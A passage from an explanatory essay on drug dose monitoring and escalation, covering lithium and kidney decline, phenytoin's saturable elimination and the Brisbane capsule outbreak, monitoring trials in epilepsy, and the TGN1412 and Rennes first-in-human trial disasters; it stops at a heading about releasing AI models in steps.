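These figures put the lower limit near 0.6, but an older British study put it nearer 0.4. In its second year, 15 per cent of patients at 0.40–0.59 relapsed, about the same as at higher levels, while 8 of the 13 patients below 0.40 did. Some of the study's patients had depression without mania, so the two studies may not be measuring the same thing.

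Because there was so little evidence, the task force polled its members, and 33 of 50 answered. Of those, 94 per cent endorsed 0.6–0.8 mmol/l as the standard range for adults. Doctors can lower the level to 0.4–0.6 if a patient responds well but has side effects, or raise it to 0.8–1.0 if the response is poor and the patient tolerates the drug. The members reached no consensus for people over 65, though most favoured starting at 0.4–0.6. They agreed that there should be a maximum, but 36 per cent chose 1.0 and 39 per cent chose 1.2. The average level in Noack and Trautner's patients would now be at the top of the adult range, although the two were mostly treating acute illness, which may need more lithium than prevention does.

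### Slow damage at normal levels

The usual measure of kidney function is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the volume of blood that the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, age and sex. Doctors generally regard a value below 60 ml/min as a sign of impaired kidney function.

van der Aa, Zittema and colleagues (2026), in *A Significant Decline of Glomerular Filtration Rate*, followed 196 Dutch patients on lithium for a median of almost nine years. Their average lithium level was 0.70, in the middle of the recommended range. Half of them lost more than 0.79 ml/min of kidney function a year, about twice the 0.4 that another study had found in the general Dutch population. At that rate, a patient who started at the group's average of 81.5 would take 27 years to fall to 60. But 11 per cent of patients lost more than 2.5 ml/min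 a year, which would take them there in under nine. By the end, four patients had fallen below 30.

Kidney function declined faster at higher lithium levels, which van der Aa and colleagues regard as support for a direct causal effect. The evidence is suggestive, but the study had no comparison group of people with bipolar disorder on other drugs, and it did not account for other illnesses that can also harm the kidneys.

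Other studies differ on the size of the problem. *Determinants of Kidney Function and Accuracy of Kidney Microcysts Detection* contrasts a study by Shine and colleagues of about 2,500 lithium patients, which found an increased risk of moderate kidney disease, with a meta-analysis by McKnight and colleagues, which found an average eGFR only 6 ml/min lower than in people not on lithium. Another meta-analysis, cited by van der Aa and colleagues, found impaired kidney function in a quarter of lithium users, and roughly double the odds of it compared with psychiatric patients on other drugs. These results conflict less than they seem to, because many older people have an eGFR not far above 60, and a loss of 6 takes some of them below it. Gitlin and Bauer (2023), in *Key questions on the long term renal effects of lithium*, conclude that most but not all studies find more chronic kidney disease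 with lithium.

The lithium level gives little warning of this decline, because the doctor keeps correcting the level by changing the dose. If the eGFR of the patient on 1,120 mg a day slowly falls from 80 to 60, and lithium clearance falls in proportion, the doctor will gradually cut the dose to 840 mg to keep the level at 0.7. Every reading could be normal while the kidneys lose a quarter of their function. The falling dose is a clue, but a doctor would notice it only by looking back over several years of prescriptions.

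It is less clear whether stopping lithium halts the damage. Fransson, Werneke and colleagues (2025), in *Kidney function decline improves after lithium discontinuation*, studied 168 Swedish patients who stopped after long treatment. They had been losing 1.58 ml/min of kidney function a year, and afterwards the loss was close to zero. Among the Dutch patients who stopped, the median loss fell from 1.3 to 0.27 ml/min a year, but the difference was not statistically significant, probably because only 33 people were followed up.

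Doctors often stop lithium after a run of bad kidney results, and such runs tend to be followed by better results by chance, so stopping could look more useful than it is. The Swedish study partly addresses this concern, because 48 patients went back on lithium and the decline in their kidney function returned to 1.71 ml/min a year. The benefit of stopping was also largest in patients with the worst kidneys, which is evidence against a point of no return. But stopping lithium raises the risk of relapse and suicide, so better kidney results alone do not make it the right choice.

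Lithium can also affect the thyroid and parathyroid glands. It interferes with the release of thyroid hormone, and Shine and colleagues found an underactive thyroid more than twice as often in people on lithium as in others. The symptoms include tiredness, weight gain and low mood, which a doctor can easily mistake for bipolar depression and treat with more lithium. The parathyroids, four small glands in the neck, control calcium. A French study of 248 patients, *Long-term lithium therapy and risk of chronic kidney disease, hyperparathyroidism and hypercalcemia*, linked longer treatment to overactive parathyroids, high blood calcium, and a loss of kidney function of 2.9 ml/min a year, more than three times the Dutch figure. The French patients came from a university hospital and were on average about nine years older than the Dutch patients at the start of their study, which may explain part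 of the difference.

### Whether patients get the tests

Each kind of harm needs its own test. *Evaluation of Lithium Monitoring Practices for Patients* (Nafiu, Siddique and Moyal, 2025) lists the monitoring intervals used to audit a community mental health team in England.

| Test | What it can reveal | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium level | A dose that is too high or too low | 3 months |
| Creatinine and eGFR | Loss of kidney function | 6 months |
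| Thyroid function | An underactive thyroid | 6 months |
| Calcium | Overactive parathyroids | 6 months |

Many patients on lithium do not get their blood tests on time. *Towards a Safe and Effective Lithium Therapeutic Range for Older Adults* (2026) reports that only 24 per cent of 5,503 older people on lithium in Ontario had a lithium test within 90 days, and a third had none within a year. Just 13 per cent had the recommended yearly calcium test. Among 1,583 Dutch outpatients, doctors checked the lithium level in 65 per cent of six-month periods.

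In a Scottish audit, *Lithium Monitoring Within NHS Forth Valley 2020*, Carbarns (2022) found that 90 per cent of patients had their kidney tests on time and 85 per cent their thyroid tests, but only 69 per cent had a lithium test and 63 per cent a calcium test. Carbarns attributes part of the shortfall to the pandemic, when patients had fewer appointments. Doctors seem to be more careful at the start of treatment. In *Audit*, Chari, Abbas and Dhesi (2021) found that, of 128 people starting lithium in Leicestershire, 92 per cent had a kidney test first and 89 per cent a thyroid test.

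*Standards of lithium monitoring in mental health trusts in the UK* (Collins, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) reports the first national audit of lithium monitoring in Britain. Among patients who had taken lithium for at least a year, 30 per cent had as many tests of their lithium level as the guidelines required, 55 per cent had enough kidney tests and 50 per cent had enough thyroid tests. The audit's findings and reports of harm to patients led the National Patient Safety Agency to issue an alert in December 2009 telling health services to set up reliable systems for monitoring lithium.

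The higher figures from Forth Valley do not show that the alert worked. That audit covered one Scottish health board and counted patients with a recent test, whereas the national audit counted tests over a whole year. Measuring the alert's effect would require the same count in the same clinics before and after it, and preferably also in clinics that had not received it. More than 15 years later, Nafiu and colleagues checked 18 patients in West Yorkshire and still judged the monitoring to be below standard.

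## Phenytoin and dose steps that have unequal effects

Phenytoin prevents epileptic seizures by blocking sodium channels, the pores that let nerve cells fire rapidly. Doctors have prescribed it since the late 1930s and usually aim for a blood level of 10 to 20 milligrams per litre (mg/l). They can adjust a lithium dose in proportion to the change they want in the blood level, but adjusting phenytoin this way can poison the patient. Near the top of the target range, raising the dose by an eighth can more than double the level. Doctors therefore have a strong reason to measure phenytoin in the blood, although randomised trials in epilepsy have not found that routine blood tests improve patients' outcomes.

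### An enzyme near its limit

The liver removes phenytoin mainly with CYP2C9, the enzyme that also breaks down the stronger form of warfarin. With most drugs, the enzymes have plenty of spare capacity, so the body removes twice as much when the level doubles. Ordinary doses of phenytoin use up much of that capacity. As the level climbs, removal speeds up less and less and approaches a maximum. Pharmacologists call this saturable elimination and describe it with the Michaelis–Menten equation:

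removal rate = Vmax × level / (Km + level)

Vmax is the most phenytoin the body can remove in a day, in milligrams. Km is the blood level, in mg/l, at which it removes half that amount. At steady state, the dose rate (milligrams a day) equals the removal rate. Solving for the level gives

steady-state level = Km × dose rate / (Vmax − dose rate)

As the dose rate approaches Vmax, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the steady-state level rises steeply. At or above Vmax, the drug never reaches a steady state and builds up for as long as the patient keeps taking it.

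Suppose that a patient has a Vmax of 500 mg a day and a Km of 5 mg/l.

| Daily dose | Steady-state level | Rise from the dose above | Time from first dose to 90% of steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mg | 7.5 mg/l | – | 6 days |
| 350 mg | 11.7 mg/l | 4.2 mg/l | 9 days |
| 400 mg | 20 mg/l | 8.3 mg/l | 20 days |
| 450 mg | 45 mg/l | 25 mg/l | 75 days |

Each dose increase is 50 mg. The first brings the patient's blood level into the target range, the second raises it to the top of that range, and the third takes it past 40 mg/l, where coma may occur according to *Phenytoin as seizure prophylaxis in hematopoietic stem cell transplantation with busulfan conditioning*.

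The times in the last column assume that the drug spreads through 50 litres, which is about right for a 70 kg adult based on the figures in *Role of pharmacogenomics for prevention of hypersensitivity reactions induced by aromatic antiseizure medications* (2025). The times lengthen because the body has less and less spare capacity to bring removal into balance with intake. At a level of 20 mg/l, this patient removes 400 mg a day. If the dose goes up to 450 mg, 50 mg is left over on the first day, which raises the level by 1 mg/l. The level has another 25 mg/l to climb, and the daily surplus shrinks as the level rises.

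The usual rule of waiting five half-lives doesn't work for phenytoin because its half-life isn't fixed. *New Methods Used in Pharmacokinetics and Therapeutic Monitoring of the First and Newer Generations of Antiepileptic Drugs* gives a range of 7 to 42 hours, and longer when the enzyme is saturated. If the patient in the example stopped taking the drug, the level would take about 11 hours to halve from 2 mg/l, 32 hours from 20 mg/l and 62 hours from 45 mg/l.

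*Super-Refractory Status Epilepticus* describes the rate of phenytoin removal as rising in proportion to the blood level up to 10 mg/l and staying constant above that. Under the equation, the rate levels off more gradually. In the example, the body removes the drug at half its maximum rate at 5 mg/l, two-thirds at 10 and four-fifths at 20.

### Smaller steps near the top

If the patient on 350 mg has a level of 11.7 and the doctor wants 15, simple proportion gives 350 × 15/11.7, or about 450 mg. That dose would raise the level to 45. Putting the desired level into the first equation gives the right dose, 500 × 15/(5 + 15) = 375 mg.

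The same calculation gives 333 mg a day for a level of 10 and 400 mg for a level of 20. The whole target range spans 67 mg a day, less than one common 100 mg capsule. Adding a 100 mg capsule to a daily dose of 300 mg would take this patient from below the range to the top of it. Adding two 30 mg capsules would take them to 12.9. A doctor can raise the dose in large steps while the level is well below 10, but within the range should raise it by about 30 mg at a time, and by less above 15.

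Doctors also need to wait longer between steps. A week after an increase from 350 to 400 mg, this patient's level would be 16. A doctor who thought the level had stopped rising might add another 50 mg, which would eventually bring it to 45. A doctor who waited three weeks would see a level of nearly 19 and would probably leave the dose alone.

Vmax and Km differ between patients, and a doctor knows neither at the start. *Update on the Genetic Polymorphisms of Drug-Metabolizing Enzymes in Antiepileptic Drug Therapy* describes a British study of 269 patients in which people with one defective copy of the CYP2C9 gene needed 13 per cent less phenytoin, and those with two needed 30 per cent less. If the patient in the example had a Vmax of 400 instead of 500, the blood level would settle at 35 mg/l on 350 mg a day and would never settle on 400 mg.

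Two steady-state readings on different doses are enough to work out Vmax and Km. The equation rearranges to dose = Vmax − Km × (dose/level). At 300 mg the ratio of dose to level is 300/7.5 = 40, and at 350 mg it is 350/11.7 = 30. The dose rose by 50 while the ratio fell by 10, so Km is 50/10 = 5, and Vmax is 300 + 5 × 40 = 500. But a small error in a reading can greatly change the predicted level. If the second reading had been 10.7 instead of 11.7, the predicted level on 450 mg would be about 25 instead of 45.

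Real patients can have even larger jumps. Birkett, Graham and colleagues, in *Multiple drug interactions with phenytoin*, describe a 49-year-old woman with epilepsy and alcoholism who at first seemed resistant to large doses. A 30 per cent increase then raised her level about tenfold and poisoned her severely. The equation gives a jump of this size if her dose before the increase was already about three-quarters of her Vmax. The researchers thought heavy drinking had earlier sped up her enzymes, which may have slowed again in the meantime and added to the jump.

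Stopping the drug may not bring the level down quickly either. The Asia Pacific Association of Medical Toxicology published the case of a woman who became confused and unsteady during two weeks on phenytoin after brain surgery. Her level was almost twice the top of the range. Doctors stopped the drug, but her level stayed high for ten days and fell only when they gave her repeated doses of activated charcoal, which traps drugs in the gut. A genetic test found that both her copies of the CYP2C9 gene were a slow type.

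Phenytoin blood readings can also be misleading when a patient is short of albumin. About 90 per cent of the drug in the blood is normally attached to proteins, mostly albumin, and only the rest is free to act. Laboratories often measure the total. If low albumin leaves 20 per cent of the drug free instead of 10, a total of 8 mg/l looks too low, but the free level is 1.6 mg/l, within its target range of 1 to 2. If the doctor raised the total to 15, the free level could reach 3.

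This is one possible reason for the low readings in *Therapeutic drug monitoring of antiepileptic drugs in the West Bank, Palestine* (2026), which covers 25 years of results from a network of laboratories. It found that 31 per cent of phenytoin readings were within the target range and 57 per cent were below it. The researchers did not conclude that doctors were prescribing too little, because the laboratories had no record of patients' albumin, and missed tablets or badly timed samples could also explain the low readings.

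### The Australian outbreak

In 1968 and 1969, people with epilepsy in Australia began to show signs of phenytoin poisoning. Too much of the drug disturbs the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. *A systematic review of phenytoin intoxication* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) covered 104 later cases caused by a combination tablet. Of these patients, 85 per cent were dizzy, 85 per cent were unsteady and 25 per cent saw double. Poisoning might also cause seizures, which a doctor could take as a reason to raise the dose.

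Doctors in Brisbane measured the blood phenytoin levels of affected patients. They found that 87 per cent had levels above the target range, and all of those patients were taking the same brand (Tyrer, Eadie and colleagues, 1970, *Outbreak of anticonvulsant intoxication in an Australian city*). Every patient recovered on a lower dose. Several months before the outbreak, the manufacturer had changed the capsules' excipient, or inactive filler.

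The old capsules contained calcium sulphate and the new ones lactose. Bochner and colleagues found that patients absorbed less phenytoin from the capsules with calcium sulphate and passed more of it in their faeces (Amaral Silva, Davies and Löbenberg, 2018, *Are Excipients Inert?*). In 1972 they reported that the solubility of almost a quarter of the phenytoin in the old capsules had changed before patients took it. Doctors had adjusted patients' doses to old capsules that delivered less phenytoin than the label stated. Those doses were too high with the new capsules, even though the new capsules were no stronger than labelled.

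Saturable elimination made the consequences much worse. If the patient in the example took 450 mg a day in the old capsules and absorbed three-quarters of it, about 338 mg, the level would settle at 10.4, just inside the target range. With new capsules that release everything, the patient would absorb a third more and the level would rise toward 45. For a drug that the body removes in proportion to its level, the same change would have raised the level only to about 14, and few people would have noticed.

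Doctors could not find the cause in the prescriptions, because the number of milligrams was the same as before. Withering had known that his foxglove leaves varied in strength, but doctors in Brisbane had good reason to think that a capsule with the same name and stated dose was the same treatment. Blood levels confirmed that patients had too much phenytoin, and the brand they shared suggested where the excess came from.

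Researchers are still unsure exactly how calcium sulphate reduced the drug's absorption. Bochner's team suspected that a poorly soluble calcium salt had formed inside the capsules. Amaral Silva and colleagues found that the two powders did not react when mixed dry but did react when water was present. Moisture from the air may have been enough. They also made capsules with calcium sulphate and with lactose, and timed how fast each dissolved in water. The two versions scored 52 for similarity, and the FDA counts scores of 50 or more as similar, so a switch like the Australian one might have passed that test.

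The Brisbane doctors also compared three other brands in *Blood phenytoin concentrations produced by ingestion of three different phenytoin preparations* (Appleton, Eadie and colleagues). The brands generally produced equivalent blood levels, but not in every patient. An average can hide these exceptions, because a small difference in absorption changes the blood level far more in a patient whose dose is close to their Vmax.

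Regulators were more watchful when Pfizer changed the inactive ingredients of its Dilantin brand in 2018. NSW Health (2018), the health department of New South Wales, warned that the new capsules might dissolve more slowly and advised a blood test 7 to 10 days after the switch. A test that early would detect a large change but could understate it. In the example of the Australian capsules, the level on day 10 would be about 23, only half its eventual level. The new Dilantin had passed tests of equivalence with the old, but Medsafe (2019), New Zealand's medicines regulator, described three reports of seizures associated with the change. Three reports can't establish that the change caused the seizures, because people with epilepsy sometimes have seizures on an unchanged drug.

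### Whether routine blood tests help patients

Measuring blood levels helped solve the Australian outbreak, but that doesn't show that testing everyone regularly reduces seizures or side effects. In *Therapeutic drug monitoring in epilepsy treatment* (1998), SBU, Sweden's agency for assessing health technology, graded the evidence that patients benefit from monitoring as "poor", the third of its four grades.

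Fröscher and colleagues published a randomised trial in 1981 in which they invited doctors in one group to adjust doses so that their patients' blood levels reached the target range. The monitored patients did no better than the others. Many of them took more than one epilepsy drug, which makes it hard to tell what effect a change in any one drug's level had.

Jannuzzi, Cian and colleagues (2000), in *A multicenter randomized controlled trial on the clinical impact of therapeutic drug monitoring*, studied 180 people aged 6 to 65 with newly diagnosed epilepsy, each treated with a single drug. They randomly assigned patients to dosing by blood level or by seizures and side effects alone. Patients and doctors knew the group assignments, and follow-up lasted up to two years.

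| | Dosed by blood level | Dosed on clinical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average level outside the target range in the first months | 8% | 25% |
| Twelve months without seizures | 60% | 61% |
| No seizures since starting treatment | 38% | 41% |
| Side effects | 48% | 47% |
| Completed two years | 62% | 67% |

Far fewer patients in the monitored group had blood levels outside the target range, but monitoring made no visible difference to their health. The target ranges may matter less than doctors assumed, which would not be surprising, since many come from small early studies. The trial may also have had little chance of finding a benefit. Only 17 in every 100 patients were in range because of the monitoring. Even if half of those 17 stopped having seizures, the remission rate would rise by only 8 or 9 percentage points.

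A trial of this size could not reliably detect such a gain. With about 90 patients in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in remission runs from roughly 15 percentage points worse with monitoring to 13 points better. Cochrane's *Therapeutic monitoring of antiepileptic drugs for epilepsy*, which covered literature up to early 2010, included only this trial and described it as under-powered. The review found no clear evidence to support routine monitoring in newly diagnosed patients on one drug, but did not rule out a benefit.

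Most patients in the trial took carbamazepine, valproate or phenobarbital. Few took phenytoin, the drug with the strongest case for blood tests, so the trial provides little evidence about it. Jannuzzi and colleagues made this point and recommended testing selected patients instead of everyone.

A later trial in Lausanne had a better design but also left out phenytoin. Aícua-Rapún, André and colleagues (2020), in *Therapeutic drug monitoring newer antiepileptic drugs*, took blood from all 151 patients at every visit but showed the results to the doctors of only half. The other doctors saw the levels only if treatment failed, for example because the patient had two seizures with loss of awareness or had to stop the drug. After a year, 58 per cent of patients whose doctors routinely saw the levels had avoided failure, compared with 53 per cent of the rest. The difference could easily be due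 to chance, and the investigators had planned the trial to detect a gap of 20 percentage points.

The doctors adjusted doses about equally often in the two groups, 43 times with the results and 38 times without. Patients with at least half their readings in the target range did no better than those with fewer. Aícua-Rapún and colleagues think the results didn't help mainly because levels of these newer drugs are only loosely linked to their effects. That explanation fits lamotrigine and levetiracetam, the two most common drugs in the trial, whose levels were much the same whether or not treatment had failed. It fits phenytoin less well. The doctors were also epilepsy specialists, who may judge doses well without the results, so family doctors might benefit more from having them.

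Defenders of monitoring accept that the trials have not shown a benefit. Patsalos, Berry and colleagues base their case on non-randomised studies and everyday experience in *Antiepileptic drugs*, a 2008 position paper for the International League Against Epilepsy. In one such study, cited by the Lausanne team, patients had fewer seizures and side effects when doctors adjusted phenytoin and phenobarbital doses in response to blood levels. As with the early comparison of digoxin testing, the result could be explained by more careful doctors rather than by the monitoring itself. In *Cost-effectiveness of therapeutic drug monitoring of perampanel for pediatrics with epilepsy*, Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025) compared children taking a newer drug with and without monitoring, but they did not assign the children at random either.

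The defenders' stronger argument is that doctors can use a blood level to answer a particular question. If seizures continue on a normal dose, for example, the level can help show whether the patient is taking the tablets. Pregnancy, kidney or liver disease and a newly added drug can change the level on a fixed dose. People with severe intellectual disability may be unable to describe dizziness or double vision, so their doctors can learn less from symptoms. The Lausanne trial excluded patients who could not consent, including some of those most likely to benefit from monitoring.

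Even then, a level in the target range does not mean that the dose is right. The Lausanne team cites studies in which patients had good seizure control below the published range, and raising their dose just to reach it would expose them to side effects without benefit. St. Louis (2009), in *Monitoring Antiepileptic Drugs*, warns that patients may make the opposite mistake and assume that a reading in the range protects them from seizures even if they sleep badly or miss tablets.

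The main reason to test a patient's blood before and after a phenytoin dose increase is the way the body removes the drug. A doctor can't tell from symptoms alone whether the next 50 mg will add 4 mg/l or 25. A trial could still measure how much harm the tests prevent. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in remission from 60 to 70 per cent, it would need about 350 patients in each group, all on phenytoin, and recruiting them gets harder as doctors turn to newer drugs. Poisoning would be a more useful main outcome than remission, but the investigators could not ethically leave a doctor unaware of a level of 45 mg/l. They could adapt the Lausanne design so that a laboratory withheld ordinary results from half the doctors but reported dangerous ones at once.

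## Two drug trials in which a low start and small steps did not protect volunteers

Doctors who adjust digoxin or phenytoin know roughly where harm begins from decades of experience with other patients, but nobody knows this when people first take a new drug. Investigators use laboratory and animal results to choose a very low first dose, which they give to a small group, usually of healthy volunteers. If nobody is seriously harmed, the next group gets a higher dose. Disasters are rare, with 12 deaths reported in such early trials worldwide over about 50 years, and the drug may have caused five of them. But in London in 2006, the first dose of a new antibody put six men in intensive care. In Rennes in 2016, a drug that 13 groups had taken without serious problems killed a volunteer in the next group.

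### Choosing the first dose

Researchers can set the first human dose using animal tests. They find the highest dose that does the animals no visible harm (the "no observed adverse effect level", or NOAEL), convert it to the equivalent human dose, and divide by a safety factor, often ten. They can instead start from the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people (the "minimal anticipated biological effect level", or MABEL). They estimate this from how tightly the drug binds its target and how human cells respond to it in the laboratory.

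The two methods can give similar answers. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* describes both calculations for an antibody that directs immune cells against tumours. The animal results gave a starting dose of 3.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, after a tenfold safety factor. A laboratory test of how well the drug killed cells gave 4.9 nanograms per kilogram, the dose at which the drug's peak level in the blood should produce a tenth of its maximum effect. The researchers chose a starting dose of 3 nanograms per kilogram.

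*An IQ consortium analysis of starting dose selection* looked back at trials of conventional cancer drugs and found that a first dose based on the NOAEL from animal studies would have been safe in 82 per cent of them. In the other 12 trials, it would have exceeded the highest dose patients could tolerate or the dose later recommended. A much lower first dose, however, may be too small to help the first patients. For drugs that strongly stimulate the immune system, *Immunocytokines in cancer* recommends basing the first dose mainly on the expected effect, since these drugs can cause severe reactions at levels that looked safe in animals.

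### TGN1412 in London

The German company TeGenero was developing the antibody TGN1412 for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. The antibody attaches to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. T cells normally become active only after another receptor recognises a foreign substance, but TGN1412 can activate them without that. In animals it mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which suppress immune reactions, so researchers expected it to calm an overactive immune system.

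Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg), which is equivalent to about 16 mg/kg in a person when adjusted for body size. A tenfold safety factor would have allowed a first dose of 1.6 mg/kg. The volunteers got 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose.

Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the hospital doctors who took over the volunteers' care, describe the trial in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. On 13 March 2006, starting at 8 a.m., eight healthy men received infusions ten minutes apart, six of TGN1412 and two of salt water. The last infusion began 70 minutes after the first. Headaches started 50 to 90 minutes after an infusion, so most of the men had received theirs before anyone could have felt ill.

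All six men on the drug had a cytokine storm, a surge in the signalling proteins that immune cells use to start inflammation. The median level of one of these proteins, tumour necrosis factor alpha, rose from 2.8 picograms per millilitre to 1,760 within an hour and nearly 4,700 within four. Within 12 to 16 hours the men were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. An outside laboratory analysed the blood samples taken at eight hours, so the trial's doctors did not have the results while the men were getting worse. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one of those two had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

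Regulators found no contamination and no error in how the drug was made or given. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* traces the cytokine storm to effector memory T cells, which have responded to an infection before and react quickly. These cells carry CD28 in people but not in the monkeys used for testing, a difference nobody knew about in 2006. The monkeys' cells could not have caused a cytokine storm at any dose, so the 500-fold margin gave no protection against one.

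This explanation may be incomplete. *Living in LALA land* argues that researchers have underestimated the role of the antibody's Fc region, the end that attaches to other immune cells. Accounts also differ on whether the monkey studies gave any warning. Suntharalingam and colleagues report that the animal studies had shown no cytokine release of this type, but a review titled *TGN1412* mentions a low-level release in monkeys that should have prompted more caution.

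A better guide would have been the share of CD28 receptors that the first dose would occupy. A British expert group later calculated that 0.1 mg/kg had occupied 86 to 91 per cent of them. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* reports laboratory measurements of about 45 to 80 per cent. For stimulating drugs of this kind, companies commonly choose a first dose that occupies no more than 10 per cent. In the simplest model of binding,

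share of receptors occupied = C / (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors. At 90 per cent, C is nine times K, and at 10 per cent it is a ninth of K. To occupy only 10 per cent, the first dose would therefore have had to be 81 times smaller. If 0.1 mg/kg really occupied 45 per cent, a dose about seven times smaller would have been enough. Russian investigators later gave volunteers the same antibody again, starting at about a thousandth of the London dose, and saw no cytokine storm.

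### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes

BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Anandamide is a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Bial hoped to use the drug for nerve pain and hired Biotrial to test it in Rennes. The *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016), by an independent committee that the French medicines agency (ANSM) set up, reconstructs the trial.

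The first dose was 0.25 mg, about 1/400 of the amount that animal results suggested would be harmless in people. Between July and October 2015, eight groups took single doses rising from 0.25 to 100 mg. Each group had six people on the drug and two on placebo, and one person on the drug and one on placebo took their capsules before the rest. Later groups took the drug daily for ten days, and everyone in a group started together.

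| Daily dose | Increase from the previous dose | Total taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | – | 25 mg | No serious effects |
| 5 mg | 2 times | 50 mg | No serious effects |
| 10 mg | 2 times | 100 mg | Brief blurred vision in two people |
| 20 mg | 2 times | 200 mg | No serious effects |
| 50 mg | 2.5 times | 250–300 mg | Brain injury and one death |
| 100 mg | 2 times | – | Planned but never given |

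The 50 mg group began on 6 January 2016. On the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose, one volunteer went into hospital seriously ill. At 8 the next morning, before the results of his brain scan were available, the other five on the drug took a sixth dose, and dosing stopped later that day. The committee inferred that Biotrial had not at first thought the drug could be responsible for the illness.

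The first volunteer was brain-dead three days after falling ill. Four of the other five also developed symptoms, including headaches, poor coordination and memory problems. Two of them still had symptoms when they left hospital. Scans of four of the five people who fell ill showed damage on both sides of the hippocampus and in the brainstem, a pattern the committee had not seen before. The two people on placebo stayed well.

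### Three explanations

The committee thought a dosing error, an infection or a shared genetic trait very unlikely, and concluded that the harm came from the amount of drug taken over several days. Others had taken 100 mg at once, or 20 mg a day for ten days, without injury. The single-dose results suggested a half-life of about ten hours. At that rate, someone on 50 mg a day would never have had more than about 62 mg in their body, less than the people who took a single 100 mg dose. Even with a half-life of 24 hours, the amount would have reached only about 100 mg. In some volunteers, blood levels were still rising slightly at the fifth and sixth doses, so the drug's half-life in them was probably longer than ten hours. The committee also suspected that the drug had gradually built up in the brain, which blood tests would not detect.

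A second explanation is that the drug acted on targets other than FAAH. A dose of 5 mg already blocked the enzyme almost completely, and people on 20 mg had stayed well, so blocking FAAH probably did not cause the injuries, and any extra drug could only act elsewhere. BIA 10-2474 blocked other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration needed for FAAH, compared with about 14,000 times for a similar drug from Pfizer. FAAH belongs to a family of around 300 enzymes, and Bial had tested the drug on only three others of them.

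Later investigations support this explanation. According to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency concluded that the harm came from unintended targets specific to BIA 10-2474. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH blockers without similar injuries. *Alcohol-Endocannabinoid Interactions* mentions later research that found such targets and linked them to disturbed metabolism and cell death.

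The committee also blamed the way Biotrial raised the dose. Animal results had suggested that people would need 10 to 40 mg to block FAAH completely. In fact 5 mg was enough, so the planned maximum of 100 mg was 20 times the dose needed. The committee thought the investigators should have revised their plan once they had results from volunteers. Instead, they made the largest relative increase near the end, from 20 to 50 mg. Their latest blood results then came from the 10 mg group, so they did not yet know that with repeated doses of 20 mg and above, exposure to the drug rose faster than the dose, as it does with phenytoin.

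Some researchers see earlier warnings in the animal studies. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* points to several animal deaths, and to weakness and poor coordination even below toxic doses. ANSM's committee did not think the animal results should have prevented the trial. It warned that after an accident, it is easy to find matching signs in animals given very high doses. Bial stressed that the committee had found no breach of the rules, as Medical Xpress (2016) reported, but the committee also thought that following rules had replaced common sense.

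### What the new European guidance would have changed

After the London trial, the British expert group recommended giving the first dose of a drug like TGN1412 to one person, then waiting long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else (CORDIS, the European Union's research news service). EMA issued its first guideline on such trials in 2007. The Rennes committee found that BIA 10-2474 would not have counted as a high-risk drug under that guideline, which advised little more than caution in raising doses. After the Rennes trial, EMA replaced the 2007 guideline with its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which took effect in February 2018.

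Under the revised guideline, healthy volunteers should start below the dose expected to have a pharmacological effect, unless there is a strong scientific reason to start higher. This rule would probably have prevented the disaster in London if laboratory tests on human cells had shown how strongly the drug acts. It would have made little difference in Rennes. The first dose of 0.25 mg blocked about half of the volunteers' FAAH, so a lower start would have been appropriate, but the injuries came at a daily dose 200 times as high.

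The guideline's limit on the highest dose matters more for Rennes. Healthy volunteers should generally take no more than the dose that produces the drug's full intended effect. If Biotrial had applied this limit strictly to the volunteers' own results, it would have stopped near 5 mg. But investigators may go higher if they can justify it scientifically. Based on the animal results alone, the limit could also have been as high as 40 mg, so it would have protected the volunteers only if Biotrial had lowered it during the trial.

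In staggered dosing, one volunteer takes the drug, often alongside one on placebo, while the rest of the group waits. In London, a wait of a few hours would have left one man ill instead of six, but it would not have protected him, because his infusion would have finished long before his first symptom. In Rennes, the single-dose groups already had staggered dosing, and the guideline now calls for it with repeated doses as well. But a volunteer watched for a day or two after a first 50 mg dose would have seemed well. The wait would have had to cover at least five days of dosing to give any warning, and the guideline leaves the length of the wait to the investigators' judgement.

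The guideline also requires a review of each group's results before the next group starts, and smaller increases if blood levels rise faster than the dose. Investigators must apply the exposure limit to the highest reading in any volunteer, not the group's average. They may sometimes go ahead with incomplete blood results. None of this would have helped in London, where the first dose caused the harm. In Rennes, full results from the 20 mg group might have led to a next dose of 30 mg instead of 50. If the injuries depended on the total amount taken, they might still have occurred, because a group taking 30 mg a day would have passed 250 mg on the ninth day. If they depended on the level in the brain, and that level had settled, 30 mg a day might have been safe.

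Better monitoring might have caught the injuries earlier. The committee recommended psychological interviews and cognitive tests in early trials of drugs that act on the brain, and *Beyond Body Weight* recommends brain scans as well. Nobody knows whether any of these would have shown a problem before the fifth day.

The Rennes protocol required the trial to stop only if four of the eight volunteers in a group had severe reactions. Under the revised guideline, dosing must stop after one serious reaction, or after severe reactions in two people in the same group. In London each man had a single dose, so a stopping rule would have helped only if the waits between volunteers had been longer. In Rennes the revised rule could have spared five people their sixth dose, but it applies only if investigators think the drug may have caused the reaction, and Biotrial apparently did not think so that morning.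 It is also unclear how much the sixth dose added to the injuries, because the volunteer who died had taken five doses and everyone who took six survived.

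## Releasing more capable AI models in steps

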